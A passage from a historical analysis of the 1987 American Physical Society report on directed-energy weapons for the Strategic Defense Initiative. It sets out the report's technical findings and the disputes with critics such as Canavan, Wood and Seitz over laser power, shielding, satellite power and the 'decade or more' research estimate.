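The study group also found problems with the optics. A single telescope that must be steered rapidly can be only about 8 meters wide, so a larger one would have to combine several smaller mirrors and keep them aligned to within a fraction of a wavelength. Commercial equipment could control several hundred of the small pistons that align the mirrors, but the group estimated that a weapon would need between 10,000 and 100,000.

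Aiming was also hard because sensors detect a rising missile by its flame, which is far brighter than the missile, and the missile's position within the flame changes with the altitude, fuel and motor. The defender would need to aim to within one microradian, or two meters at a distance of 2,000 kilometers. The group doubted that heat sensors alone could achieve this accuracy and expected the defense to need radar, or a laser working like radar.

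The group estimated that each satellite would use 100 to 700 kilowatts continuously just to stay ready. It concluded that the satellites would need nuclear reactors, perhaps a hundred or more in all, an estimate that critics attacked. In battle, an electrically powered weapon would draw about a gigawatt and burn more than five tons of chemical fuel a minute, although the group later softened this passage as well.

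The group insisted that engineers would have to solve all these problems together. A more powerful laser, for instance, puts more strain on its own mirrors. A one-gigawatt beam on a small mirror of 100 square centimeters delivers 10 megawatts to each square centimeter. Even if the coating absorbs only one part in 10,000, the mirror takes in a kilowatt of heat per square centimeter and needs active cooling. The group was fairly optimistic about this problem because manufacturers had already demonstrated such coatings.

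### Clouds and air

A laser on the ground needs no fuel in orbit and is easier to repair, but it has to fire through the weather. Because of clouds, the country would have to build at least five lasers, at widely separated sites, for every one it wanted in battle. The group calculated 99.7 percent availability for five sites, which means clouds would still block all of them for about 26 hours in an average year, and an enemy who watches weather satellites could attack during those hours. Seven sites would cut that time to less than three hours. The calculation holds only if the sites are farther apart than weather systems are wide. Each site would also need several large telescopes a few kilometers apart, because of local clouds.

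Even in clear air, turbulence breaks up a beam and, according to Yariv, can spread it over an angle thousands of times wider than the ideal one. The proposed fix was to shine a weak laser down from the relay mirror, measure how the air distorted it, and bend a flexible mirror on the ground so that the weapon's beam started out with the opposite distortion. Researchers had made this work on Mount Haleakala in Hawaii with fewer than 100 pistons bending the mirror, but the group thought a weapon would need more than 10,000, each adjusting about a thousand times a second.

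The Haleakala test also used low power. A very powerful beam heats the air it passes through, and the heated air acts as a lens that spreads the beam further, which physicists call thermal blooming. Nobody had shown that the flexible mirror could correct for this, and the group warned that in some conditions correction might be impossible.

### Half a million objects

The group estimated that the Soviet missiles of the day could release half a million or more warheads and decoys. That is over three times the 154,000 in Carter's example, because Carter assumed ten decoys per warhead while the group assumed that the Soviets would add many more light ones. Yariv mentioned 200 to 300 decoys per missile, or 280,000 to 420,000 for 1,400 missiles.

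A boost-phase defense that destroyed 80 percent of the missiles would still leave 100,000 objects for the later layers to sort out. The group thought that a defense pushed beyond its capacity would fail suddenly. Suppose the midcourse layer could examine exactly 100,000 objects. If the boost-phase layer destroyed only 70 percent of the missiles, 150,000 objects would get through, and the midcourse layer would have no time to examine a third of them. For this reason the group called a good boost-phase defense "highly desirable, perhaps essential".

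Heat and radar sensors can't easily tell a warhead from a balloon, because the signals they detect come mostly from the surface, and the attacker can make the surfaces alike. A satellite with a beam weapon could tell them apart by hitting each object with a neutral particle beam and looking for the radiation that a heavy warhead gives off, or by pushing it with a laser and measuring how much it recoils. This needs 10 to 1,000 times less beam time per object than destroying a missile does, and satellites too far away to help in the boost phase could do it.

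The beam would have to move to a new target more than ten times a second. At ten a second, one weapon would need almost three hours to check 100,000 objects, but the midcourse phase lasts about 20 minutes. Checking them all in that time would take at least nine weapons working without a break, with every object in range of one of them. The group described the technique as a concept in the early stages of experiment, and it would also need many extra satellites to carry the sensors.

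### Whether the defense would survive

The group called the survival of the satellites "highly questionable". A satellite is easier to attack than a missile, which is a tough target that a laser can attack for a few minutes from far away. The satellite carries delicate sensors and mirrors, its orbit is predictable, and an enemy can choose when to attack it and do so from close by.

According to the brightness formula, a 0.2-megawatt laser at 200 kilometers puts as much light on each square centimeter as a 20-megawatt laser at 2,000 kilometers. A laser 100 times too weak for missile defense might therefore be strong enough to attack a missile defense. Soviet engineers could fail to build their own shield and still end up with a weapon against the American one. Yariv, who compared the plan to leaving a Cadillac in a high-crime area every night for ten years, guessed that it would be at least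 a thousand times easier for the Soviets to destroy the satellites than for the satellites to destroy missiles.

Armor would help only in part. The defender could cover the mirrors in peacetime but would have to open them when an attack seemed near. Much weaker light of another color might damage coatings that reflect the laser's own light very well. The United States would also need a long time to put up its satellites, and during that period the defense would be at its weakest and the Soviets would have the most reason to attack it. A successful X-ray laser would be especially dangerous, because the attacker could keep it on the ground until the last moment. Ground-based lasers would be few, large and expensive, and a cruise missile or a saboteur could reach them without meeting the missile defense.

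The group expected the Soviets to improve their missiles while the United States built its defense. Yariv estimated that spinning a missile, so that the beam could not stay on one spot, would raise the laser power needed by a factor of about three. A missile that burned out in one minute instead of about five would raise most requirements by a factor of five. Together, the two changes would raise the defender's requirements by a factor of about 15. The group did not claim to know which of these steps the Soviets would take, but it argued that the attacker's options might be cheaper and easier than the defender's and might need fewer orders of magnitude of improvement.

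### What "a decade or more" meant

Later accounts mostly repeated one sentence of the summary. Even in the best of circumstances, the group wrote, "a decade or more of intensive research" would be necessary before anyone had the knowledge for "an informed decision about the potential effectiveness and survivability" of these weapons. Designing, building and launching the system would come after that decision, if the government chose to proceed. The Scientist's headline for its excerpts was considerably more optimistic, putting Star Wars itself "A Decade or More Away". The subtitle of the co-chairs' Scientific American article, *Strategic Defense and Directed-Energy Weapons*, correctly places the gap between the laboratory and a decision to deploy.

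In its first chapter, the group also wrote that nobody could foresee a substantial beam-weapon component in a missile defense before 2000. It based this on experience with other large systems, where engineers usually freeze the technology several years before deployment and the basic science more than a decade before. On this pattern, a system ready in 2000 would have had to rely on the basic science of about 1987, which the group had just described as full of gaps. If research took until 1997, deployment would come around 2010 at the earliest. The year 2000 was thus a very cautious lower limit, and the group's reasoning implied a later date.

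At least one author disliked the estimate. Petras Avizonis, who directed the technical work on lasers and optics at the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, told an Albuquerque newspaper that ten years was a "tremendous" overgeneralization. In the article, which the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization included in its packet, he said that the work might take longer or much less time, depending on the component, and that the group had not tried to go through the components one by one in any detail. He emphasized a different finding, that no basic law of physics ruled the weapons out. Both points are consistent with the text he signed, which never said that physics forbade the weapons. His account also suggests that the estimate was the shared impression of experienced people and, unlike the power gaps, was not based on a calculation.

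The group had a practical reason for pointing out that the research was at an early stage. It warned that if the government forced an immature technology into large demonstrations, engineers would have to settle on designs that could never reach the goal, and the demonstrations would use up money that could have gone to better ideas. Yariv thought this was already a danger. He wrote that Congress was reluctant to pay for years of basic research without results, and that pressure to show results might commit the country to technologies that were "certain to fail".

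### What the group left out

The group said it would not assess cost, the demand for skilled people, arms control, the stability of the nuclear balance, or domestic and international policy. It mentioned software and the control of the battle but did not analyze them in detail, and it considered kinetic-energy weapons only where they supported beam weapons.

Some of these omissions were planned, but the grant proposal had promised cost estimates to within an order of magnitude, and the group made none. Pake explained that nobody knew enough about the hardware, which is plausible for a system without a design. But the public still had no estimate from the people best placed to make one. Yariv later estimated that the system would cost trillions of dollars, plus tens of billions a year for upkeep, though he called this "shooting wildly from the hip".

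The society argued in its press release that any defense with many satellites would require much cheaper launches. If the United States learned to launch cheaply, the Soviet Union presumably could too, and would use the savings to send up more warheads and decoys.

The study left out software, which probably made the defense look easier than it was. Yariv wrote that the members considered communication among all the parts during a nuclear war the hardest problem in the plan, and that he didn't think people even knew where to start. The Office of Technology Assessment covered software in its 1988 report.

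The effect of leaving out kinetic-energy weapons is less certain. Homing rockets were much closer to existing technology than lasers were, and by the spring of 1987 SDIO hoped to deploy them first. The group's factors of 100 and 10,000 do not apply to them.

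## The disputed numbers: the critics and the authors' replies

Within days, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) issued a press release that praised the report's chapters as an objective appraisal but called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It also complained that the research had advanced since the period the report covered. SDIO's researchers had run a free-electron laser in visible light, shortened the wavelength of their laser by a factor of 800, and made its electron source a hundred times brighter. For the neutral particle beam, they had built a continuous ion source that produced 50 percent more current than a weapon needed. They had also accelerated the full current to an energy of 5 million electron volts per particle without degrading the beam. SDIO called the step from there to higher energies "a modest extrapolation".

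These were real advances. The ion source answered a specific complaint, since the group had written that nobody had reported one that ran continuously. But SDIO did not give the power of its free-electron lasers, and power was where the group had found one of the widest gaps. If the factor of 800 starts from the 8-millimeter experiment that the group cited, the wavelength was still 10 micrometers, ten times too long. The two sides hardly disagreed about how far the particle beam had to go. Going from 5 million to 250 million electron volts, a figure that the group used in its later calculations, is a factor of 50, not far from the report's hundredfold gap. SDIO expected this step to be fairly easy and the group did not. SDIO shared the blame for the report's age, since the government had spent more than six months clearing it.

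The harshest criticism came on 19 May, when Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos and Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, gave a joint statement to the House Republican Research Committee. They alleged errors by factors of 10 to 100, all of which made missile defense look harder than it was. They also said that the summary was nearly always gloomier than the chapters, and that most reporters would read only the summary. They said this happened because the study group had expected missile defense to be extremely difficult and so hadn't rechecked results that agreed with its intuition.

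Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired the science advisory committee for SDI, appeared with them and called the report "not worthy of serious consideration". He repeated the criticism in *APS Report Has Numerous Errors*, an article in The Scientist. Two days after the briefing, Kim Holmes urged the society to withdraw the report and start again, in the Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (1987).

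The critics' most worrying claim is that every error pointed the same way, because careless mistakes should favor both sides. But the critics had little reason to look equally hard for mistakes that flattered the defense, which weakens the claim. Most of their "errors" also turned out to be differences of assumption, and nearly all such differences will point the same way when an optimist reviews a pessimist's work.

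Canavan was milder than his allies. He told Physics Today (1987) that the fault was "not in the panel's politics but in its math", and that he thought of himself as a reviewer. He worked out the numbers in a paper of about 70 pages, which Los Alamos formally issued a year later as Canavan (1988), *Directed Energy Concepts for Strategic Defense*. The study group replied on 18 June, and Representative Curt Weldon and 50 colleagues then asked Canavan to respond. In November, Physics Today printed a debate between him and the co-chairs on ten technical points (Canavan and colleagues). Bloembergen and Patel saw no disagreement about the basic physics or the equations, but the two sides put different numbers into the equations.

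### The chemical laser

Wood and Canavan were right to dispute the most prominent number in the report, the 200 kilowatts for chemical lasers in its first numbered conclusion. In chapter 3, the group itself gave a figure of more than 1 megawatt.

Physics Today found out how this had happened. The group had used the correct figure in an early draft, but SDIO changed it during the classification review. SDIO later allowed the correct figure because the magazine Aviation Week had printed it. The group then corrected chapter 3 but forgot to correct the conclusion. One member called it "an editorial boo-boo".

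In the November debate the co-chairs blamed SDIO's changing classification rules for the inconsistency. Canavan relayed SDIO's reply that it had commented only on classification and that editing was the society's job. Both accounts can be true, since SDIO kept the right number out of the report for a while and the authors then failed to restore it where most people would see it. Wood and Canavan also complained that the group had never asked SDIO for technical comments before publication, which would probably have caught the mistake. But according to Robert Park, who ran the society's public affairs office in Washington, in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, the two critics had access to the text during the months of review.

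The co-chairs corrected the gap from 100 to 20. Canavan thought that even 20 was too much. He and Wood had testified that a 5-megawatt laser with a 4-meter mirror would destroy current Soviet missiles at a high rate, and that SDIO was within a factor of three of that power. The brightness formula gives

(20 MW × 10² m²) / (5 MW × 4² m²) = 25,

so this laser is 25 times less bright than the 20-megawatt laser with a 10-meter mirror that both sides also discussed. Two assumptions can make up the difference. Canavan's satellites fire from about 1,000 kilometers instead of 2,000, which makes the beam four times as intense. Current missiles also have no laser shields, and Canavan thought that leaving part of a missile unshielded reduced the laser's task by about a factor of ten. Together these come to a factor of 40, more than enough.

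The small laser puts about 1.1 kilowatts on each square centimeter at 1,000 kilometers. It would destroy a missile that fails at 10 kilojoules per square centimeter in about nine seconds, and one that fails at 1 kilojoule per square centimeter in less than one second.

The co-chairs replied that their conclusion was about realistic future threats. That is reasonable, since the Soviets would have years to add shields, but it doesn't quite match the group's April statement that "even the least demanding" applications needed at least two more orders of magnitude. The co-chairs had a better argument about the record-setting laser, MIRACL. They said that engineers could not scale up its design to much higher power and would have to start from a different design that nobody had yet demonstrated. If so, even the corrected factor of 20 makes the task look easier than it was.

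Canavan also had a reason to prefer small lasers. By his calculation, the number of satellites needed rises only as the square root of the loss in brightness. If a laser is a quarter as bright, the country needs twice as many satellites, but if each weighs a quarter as much, the whole fleet weighs half as much. He defended his shorter range with geometry. Suppose that 100 satellites share the Earth's surface, and that their orbits concentrate them threefold over the launch sites. Each satellite then covers a circle with a radius of

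2 × 6,371 km / √(3 × 100) ≈ 740 km.

He averaged the distance to targets inside the circle, added an altitude of 500 kilometers, and got a typical range of 720 kilometers.

Bloembergen and Patel accepted that more satellites at closer range would need less power, but objected that low satellites are easier to attack. They put the minimum plausible altitude at 500 kilometers, which they calculated would mean a range of about 1,000 kilometers. Nobody could settle this without knowing how well the satellites would survive. Canavan did find support inside SDIO. He returned to the subject the next spring in *Constellation Sizing for Modest Directed Energy Platforms* (Canavan and Hammond, 1988), written with John Hammond, the director of SDIO's directed-energy office.

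### The excimer laser and the factor of 160

Wood and Canavan's most striking charge was that the group had overstated the power of an excimer laser by a factor of 160. They said that the group's own formula gave 6 megawatts, while the summary gave a billion watts. The two calculations go like this:

| | Study group | Canavan |
|---|---|---|
| Energy that must reach the missile | 25 megajoules | 1.57 megajoules |
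| Energy the laser must fire, if three-quarters is lost on the way | 100 megajoules | about 6 megajoules |
| Missiles each laser destroys per second | 10 | 1 |
| Average power of each laser | 1,000 megawatts | about 6 megawatts |
| Average power of all the lasers firing | 1,000 megawatts | about 60 megawatts |

The factor of 160 is therefore a factor of 16 in energy multiplied by a factor of 10 in the number of lasers.

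The factor of 10 comes only from how the two sides divided the work. Both assumed about ten missiles a second, but the group assigned all of them to one laser, while Canavan divided them among ten lasers, each with its own mirror in range. He could fairly say that nothing required a single laser, but the total power needed is the same either way, so this part of the "error" disappears when the totals are compared. The co-chairs added that each laser would need at least one relay mirror in space, and that clouds would make extra sites necessary, increasing Canavan's ten lasers to 50 to 70.

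The factor of 16 is about the size of the spot that the beam makes on the missile. Both sides accepted that about 5 kilojoules per square centimeter would be lethal. Canavan took a spot with a radius of 10 centimeters from an equation in the report, so

5 kJ/cm² × π × (10 cm)² ≈ 1.57 MJ.

Bloembergen and Patel said that he had misread the equation. They said 10 centimeters was the smallest spot for which the one-dimensional theory held, and so showed how large a laboratory test had to be. A real beam would have to pass through the atmosphere and be relayed by mirrors over tens of thousands of kilometers, and they expected a spot between 30 centimeters and 1 meter. They put the minimum energy on the missile at about 25 megajoules. This estimate slightly favors their own side, because the same formula gives only 14 megajoules even if the 30 centimeters is a radius.

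Still, the co-chairs had the stronger argument in this exchange. A beam through the air probably can't stay as narrow as Canavan assumed, and the group's April summary had already mentioned a larger spot. It described a spot of about one square meter on a missile attacked from space, which would take 50 megajoules at 5 kilojoules per square centimeter. The co-chairs had been less convincing in June, when Patel said that the disputed formula was for X-rays and that the group should have labeled it more clearly. Canavan replied that the group had received the calculation as one for excimer lasers, and cited his own briefing to its members in August 1985. In November the co-chairs dropped the X-ray explanation and argued about the size of the spot.

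They had also pointed out in their June reply that SDIO had made the excimer laser a backup technology, which they took as a sign of its agreement. Canavan objected that budgets determine "only what is popular" and that SDIO might have cut the program because of the report's errors.

Even if Canavan was right, the excimer laser was far from being a weapon. By his figures, it needed about 6 megajoules per pulse, roughly 600 times the 10 kilojoules that the best one had produced. Adding more lasers would not help unless engineers could combine their beams, because each pulse must be strong enough to destroy a missile on its own.

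### Free-electron lasers and particle beams

The disagreement about the free-electron laser was mostly about where to put it. Wood and Canavan described a 4-megawatt visible-light laser in orbit with a 4-meter mirror. The laser's short wavelength would make it about as bright as the 20-megawatt chemical laser with its 10-meter mirror. They assumed that it would turn 40 percent of its electricity into light and so need 10 megawatts, one-hundredth of the group's billion watts.

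Bloembergen and Patel answered that the billion watts was for one laser on the ground, firing by way of the distant relay mirror. They started from the 50 lasers of 4 megawatts each in Canavan's plan and allowed another factor of at least five, because the long path would make a bigger spot on the target:

50 × 4 MW × 5 = 1,000 MW.

The group's figure follows from Canavan's laser plus assumptions that he rejected. In a note added in proof, he reported that SDIO had agreed with him at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 15 September that one laser need not engage every missile. According to the co-chairs, however, SDIO's designers had dropped the idea of many small ground-based lasers. Canavan's calculations work much better for lasers in space, which need no relay mirrors and don't have to fire through the weather, but would be easier to attack.

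The critics had a stronger case on the neutral particle beam, which the group had included among the weapons that would draw a billion watts in battle. Wood and Canavan calculated that a current of 0.1 amperes at 100 million volts would give a beam of 10 megawatts, and assumed that each watt in the beam required three watts of electricity. The weapon would then need 30 megawatts, and they thought existing technology could supply that much power. Their figure was about a thirtieth of the group's.

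The voltage was rather low, since the group had asked for a few hundred million volts. With 250 million, Canavan got about 80 megawatts. The co-chairs' later figure was 200 megawatts, with a range from 100 to 1,000 depending on the distance and on how fast the beam had to change targets. They said they had reworded the passage "to avoid confusion", but this understated the change. Their central figure had fallen by a factor of five and was now only about 2.5 times Canavan's revised number.

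They did not answer Canavan's other complaint, that the group had set the dose needed to disable a weapon too high. The group had used 100 joules per gram for what it called massive upset. Canavan said this much energy would melt parts of a weapon or set off its explosives, and that SDIO considered 10 joules per gram enough to destroy the electronics and about 1 enough to disrupt them. He estimated that the beam could destroy a missile's electronics in about a tenth of a second.

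Fast-burn boosters finish burning before a particle beam can reach them. Wood and Canavan accused the group of overlooking another target, the bus that carries the warheads. They calculated that the bus must climb to about 90 miles before releasing light decoys, because lower down the air would slow the decoys and give them away. The beam can reach down to about 70 miles, so the defender has about 12 seconds to attack the bus with all its warheads still on board. By November both sides agreed that the bus was a good target, and the group had already listed it as one in April.

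But in 12 seconds, each satellite could destroy only one bus if structural damage took 10 seconds, as in the group's example. If a tenth of a second were enough to ruin a bus's electronics, the satellite could attack about a hundred, provided it could switch targets almost instantly. The defender would then have to trust that such a bus was harmless.

### Shielding and spinning the missiles

The Soviets could coat their missiles with material that burns off under a laser, but the added weight would reduce the number of warheads they could carry. A missile drops its first stage early, so a shield there reduces the payload only slightly. A shield on the upper stage or the bus must be carried much farther, so it reduces the payload more.

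In its worked example, the group spread six tons of shielding over a Soviet SS-18 in proportion to the mass of each stage. The missile could still carry five of its ten warheads. Wood and Canavan objected that a coating covers a surface, so its weight should be proportional to area. They thought the group had put only about a quarter of the shielding needed on the second stage and the bus. After allowing for decoys, they concluded in May that the missile would carry only one or two warheads. By November, Canavan's estimate was three to five.

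The co-chairs agreed that Canavan's arithmetic was right for six tons spread evenly, but noted that this made the coating twice as thick as the one gram per square centimeter they had assumed when calculating the power of the lasers. At the assumed thickness, an even coating would weigh three tons and leave room for six or seven warheads. They defended their original example as a simple illustration, but it poorly described how anyone would coat a missile, and Canavan had reason to ask for his own calculation in its place.

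The critics also argued, in a point the correction does not affect, that the defense would succeed without firing a shot if the Soviets gave up warheads to shield their missiles. By the critics' count, the SS-18s could carry as many as 3,000 warheads. If each missile kept six or seven out of ten, the Soviets would lose 900 to 1,200, though they could build more missiles to compensate.

Wood and Canavan accepted that a spinning missile might force the defender to make the laser two or three times as bright, but said that no one who understood missiles would try it on existing ones, because the spin would strain the fuel tanks. The co-chairs answered that the critics' original objection assumed ten turns per second, while the report discussed one. One turn per second pushes the skin of a missile three meters across outward with about six times the force of gravity, and ten turns per second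 raises that to about 600 times. Whether existing tanks could stand even the slower spin depended on details of Soviet missiles that neither side discussed.

### Power for satellites and the price of a mirror

Wood and Canavan also rejected the group's estimate that each satellite would need 100 to 700 kilowatts of standby power, which had led the group to conclude that the satellites needed nuclear reactors. They told the Republican members that a few kilowatts was typical and that the largest satellites in SDIO's plans needed little more than 10 kilowatts, which solar panels could supply. They suspected that the group had included power for radars and mirror cooling. They said that SDIO planned no radars on these satellites and that the mirrors would need cooling only during the battle.

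The critics had a point, since they could find no power budget in the report to support the group's range. But their own numbers were well below SDIO's. SDIO officials had given the group a figure of about 50 kilowatts, roughly five times what Wood and Canavan gave for the largest satellites. The authors replied that their estimate was about 100 kilowatts, only twice SDIO's. This defended the bottom of their range but said little about the top. A column in the conservative magazine National Review had put the error at a factor of 30, while Physics Today considered a factor of two a reasonable disagreement, because nobody had studied in detail how the size of the system affected power needs.

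The factor of two didn't settle whether the satellites needed reactors. Canavan thought solar panels could supply 50 kilowatts. Bloembergen and Patel answered that the panels would be large, easy targets and that radiation would wear them out over ten years in orbit. Their argument for reactors now rested on survival and reliability, and much less on the amount of power.

Russell Seitz alleged the largest error in a letter to The Wall Street Journal on 15 July, but the charge was unfounded. In the Physics Today debate, Canavan endorsed it when he warned against calculations "off by factors of 2ⁿ, if n ranges up to 20", or up to about a million. The group had written that the total system cost of the Hubble Space Telescope's 2.4-meter mirror was about $1.2 billion. The mirror itself cost $5 million to make, but according to the co-chairs, Seitz read the larger figure as its price even after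 they had pointed out the words "system cost" to him.

The original wording was clumsy because it gave the cost of a whole telescope system as the cost of its mirror, and the authors stated both figures in the final version. Confusing the two would cause an error of only a factor of 240. The group had not estimated the cost of missile defense, so it could not have been wrong about that cost by a factor of a million.

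### Where the decade came from

Physics Today introduced the debate in its November issue by asking whether "a decade or more" of research was too pessimistic an estimate, but none of the ten points that followed addressed the timeline. Holmes (1987) had already objected in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, published on 24 April, the day after the report came out, that the group had not substantiated its timeline. SDIO made the same objection in May.

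The critics were mostly right. The group's argument for the year 2000 was about how long engineers take to build a system once the science is known. Its estimate of a decade was for the research that would come before any decision to build, and the group never showed how it had arrived at that estimate.

Avizonis shared this doubt, calling the ten-year figure an overgeneralization, but he did not disown the report. *The APS Council and the DEW study* (Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues, 1987), a letter that 14 of the study's authors signed, urged members of the society to read the report itself.

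A component-by-component analysis might have begun with the growth in power that each laser needed. Closing a 20-fold gap in ten years would require raising the power by about 35 percent a year, while closing a 10,000-fold gap in the same time would require multiplying it by 2.5 every year. The group could have compared these rates with the past progress of each kind of laser. It would still have had to guess about breakthroughs, but readers could have seen why a decade might be an optimistic estimate for one weapon and too long for another.

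The critics' own estimates were not much shorter. Holmes wrote that scientists working on SDI had long said that some of these weapons would take at least ten years to develop, and Wood and Canavan said that the decade-long time scales came "as no surprise to the community". These statements are hard to reconcile with the charge that the estimate was baseless. The critics may have been more optimistic than the group, since ten years to develop a weapon is less than ten years of research before deciding whether to develop one. But SDIO itself was aiming for a decision on full-scale development in the 1990s, and ten years from the report's release was 1997, so the real disagreement was over whether the research would take longer than ten years.

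In November, Bloembergen and Patel called their conclusions realistic and said that other scientists, including some who worked on SDI, thought them too optimistic. They also stressed that the study's members held widely different political views and had reached unanimous agreement only by keeping the technical assumptions within a reasonable range. Their agreement is some evidence for the estimate, but it doesn't replace the missing analysis.

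### How each dispute came out

| Point | The critics | The authors, after their replies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power that chemical lasers had reached | Over 1 megawatt, not 0.2 | Over 1 megawatt | Conceded |
| Power that a chemical laser needs | About 5 megawatts, within a factor of 3 of the record | About 20 megawatts, a factor of 20 | Unresolved; depends on shielding and range |
| Excimer laser | About 6 megawatts for each of ten lasers | 1,000 megawatts for one laser | Unresolved; depends on the spot size and the number of lasers |
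| Free-electron laser | 4 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts | Unresolved; the critics' laser is in orbit and the authors' is on the ground |
| Electricity for a neutral particle beam | 30 megawatts, later about 80 | About 200 megawatts, down from 1,000 | Reworded; in effect a partial concession |
| Warheads left on a shielded missile, out of ten | One or two, later three to five | Six or seven | Unresolved; depends on the thickness of the shield |
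| Spinning missiles | Impractical for existing missiles | Depends on the missile's design | Unresolved |
| Fast-burn boosters | The group overlooked the bus | The bus is still a target | Unfounded |
| Power for each satellite in peacetime | A few kilowatts, a little over 10 at most | About 100 kilowatts, against SDIO's 50 | Unresolved; the need for reactors is still in dispute |
| Cost of mirrors | Wrong by a factor of up to a million | No estimate made; wording clarified | Unfounded |
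| "A decade or more" of research | No analysis to support it | A realistic estimate | Unresolved; the authors never showed a derivation |

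## Was the study independent, and should the society have taken a position?

Wood and Canavan disputed the report's numbers and ended their statement to the House Republicans, which the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization reprinted in its May packet, by attacking the society itself. They said it had skipped the normal checks on a scientific paper, relied on reviewers who already disliked SDI, and entered a policy debate without evidence. Most readers had to take the report's calculations on trust, so these charges could harm the report more than a mistake about lasers.

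### How the society checked the text

Wood and Canavan compared the society unfavorably with the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. They pointed out that the office routinely asks an agency for comments near the end of a study and prints the response with its report. The society asked SDIO only whether the text contained secrets. This is the critics' best procedural point. SDIO had the manuscript for more than six months anyway, so asking for technical comments would have added little time, and the authors could have answered objections before publication instead of in front of Congress.

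The society had some reason to be wary of inviting SDIO to comment on the physics. SDIO could already have passages removed as secret, and an invitation would have let it bargain over the secrecy and the physics together. Printing SDIO's comments separately, as the auditors do, would have removed most of that risk. Canavan had access to the text during those months, as Park noted, and could also have written to the authors himself.

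The critics also complained about the lack of peer review. A journal editor sends a submitted physics paper to at least two anonymous experts and publishes it only once they are satisfied. Wood and Canavan quoted a rule of the profession, "If it isn't peer-reviewed, it's not worth reading." They said the Council had instead asked six eminent physicists to vouch for the report.

Pake's committee asked for a better draft and helped to reject the government's cut version, so it did more than vouch for the study. But this doesn't show how closely the six reviewers checked the calculations. They had at most ten days with the final text, and they missed the contradiction between the first conclusion and chapter 3.

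An anonymous referee might have caught the error, and would have found it easier to criticize a report whose co-chairman had a Nobel Prize. But two referees could hardly have covered lasers, accelerators, optics, radar and power supplies. Many of the qualified experts worked for weapons laboratories or contractors, so readers who suspected bias would have wondered who the referees were. Because the society named its reviewers, Wood and Canavan could at least object to them.

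The report did get a thorough outside review after its release. The co-chairs wrote in Canavan and colleagues that they reached the final version only after carefully considering the critics' objections. That version corrected the laser power and reworded a few passages, but the newspapers had covered the April text.

### What the reviewers knew and thought

Wood and Canavan said that none of the six reviewers had worked in the relevant technologies for at least 25 years, and that none had ever worked on military uses of directed energy. They added that SDI spent nearly all its money on engineering and very little on basic physics. But Townes and Schawlow were leading authorities on lasers, and May came from Livermore, Wood's own laboratory. The study group cited a private communication from Townes as its source for the size of the largest telescope mirrors. He therefore had useful knowledge,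 but he also reviewed a text for which he had supplied information.

The objection is less serious because the authors included specialists from the weapons laboratories who knew the engineering, and the committee only had to judge whether their report was sound enough for the Council to adopt. Still, it would have been sensible to add a reviewer with recent experience of high-power lasers.

Wood and Canavan also accused the committee of bias. They said that two of its six members were on record as broadly opposed to SDI and that two more had privately expressed deep reservations. They compared the committee to a jury with two-thirds of its members ready to convict before the trial. They did not name the four, and nobody else can check the private remarks. Townes may have been one of the two on record, but his known objection was only to a perfect defense.

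Suppose that the count was right. Physics Today (1986) described a poll in which Peter D. Hart Research Associates telephoned 549 physicists, chosen at random from the society's 1985 directory, and interviewed each for roughly 25 minutes. They opposed SDI by nearly two to one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which also opposed SDI, paid for the poll, but the random sample makes it better evidence than a petition. At two to one, the expected number of opponents in a random group of six is

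6 × 2/3 = 4,

and about two such groups in three would have four or more. So Wood and Canavan's count, even if accurate, does not suggest that the society had packed the committee. It suggests a committee with roughly the same opinions as the rest of the profession.

A supporter of SDI could answer that the whole profession was prejudiced. Lawrence Cranberg, a physicist formerly on the Los Alamos staff, came close to saying so in the October 1987 letters pages, where Wilson and Fitch (1987) also discussed the Council's conduct. He wrote that he could predict anyone's position on a weapon, including his own, from their assumptions about the Soviet Union. As an example, he recalled Hans Bethe saying in the early 1950s that the Soviets would not build a hydrogen bomb if the United States didn't.

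Bethe replied that he must have said this in 1950, before Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in the spring of 1951. He said the design convinced him that both countries could build the bomb and that the United States therefore had to. He added that SDI had produced nothing comparable, and that four years of well-funded research had mostly shown how difficult the task was. Bethe had no part in the study, so his reply does not show whether its reviewers were as open to persuasion.

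The study group is a better test of Cranberg's rule. Avizonis told the Albuquerque newspaper that the country should build a missile defense if it was effective, and that nobody would know without much more work. Yariv was much more skeptical of the plan, but both signed the report. Wood and Canavan inadvertently supplied more evidence when they told the Republicans that they were perplexed because several authors were colleagues who had spent years on SDI-related research and had never expressed disillusionment with beam weapons to them. People in that position had professional reasons to avoid an unfavorable report, so their signatures count for more than those of known opponents.

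To reach unanimity despite their political differences, the members had limited their technical assumptions and, the co-chairs said, removed every politically motivated statement. The report therefore contained only what everyone could accept, which makes the unanimity weaker evidence than it seems. Avizonis signed the summary despite his doubts about the ten-year estimate. The members' agreement is stronger evidence for the power gaps, which several of them could check, than for the timeline.

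The co-chairs said that some scientists found the conclusions too optimistic, but did not name any of them. Even if they had, complaints from both sides would not prove that the report was right.

The critics also had commitments. Wood and Canavan told the Republicans that they worked on missile defense because they thought an effective system was a reasonable prospect within a decade, at moderate cost. Seitz chaired SDI's science advisory committee and wrote in *The APS Report* (Seitz 1987) that he had urged Congress to authorize a federally funded research center to support the program. A rule that disqualified anyone with a known opinion would have excluded all three. Having an opinion did not make the critics wrong about the power of chemical lasers or the report wrong about the gaps.

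Canavan seems to have recognized this. "There was no cabal," he told Physics Today, although his name was on the joint statement that had compared the reviewers to a biased jury. The critic who had done most of the calculations thus no longer supported the charge of bias.

### Space for the critics

Seitz also complained about the society's journals. He told the Republicans that he had asked the editor of *Reviews of Modern Physics* to print a critical paper alongside the report, and had come away thinking the society was unlikely to publish one in time. He thought standards had declined, but only for a defense program that many physicists disliked. He compared this to the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis and to Soviet scientists, especially geneticists, who had served political fashion.

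The comparison fails because scientists in those countries had adjusted their work to suit the state's politics, while the American society was publishing a report that its government considered too pessimistic.

Teller went further in a September interview with The Scientist, saying that people working on SDI had submitted their arguments for publication with the report and that the society had refused them. Bloembergen (1987), in *Letters*, replied that the critics had always been free to submit manuscripts. Both claims can be true, because a journal can consider critics' manuscripts and still decline to print them with the report.

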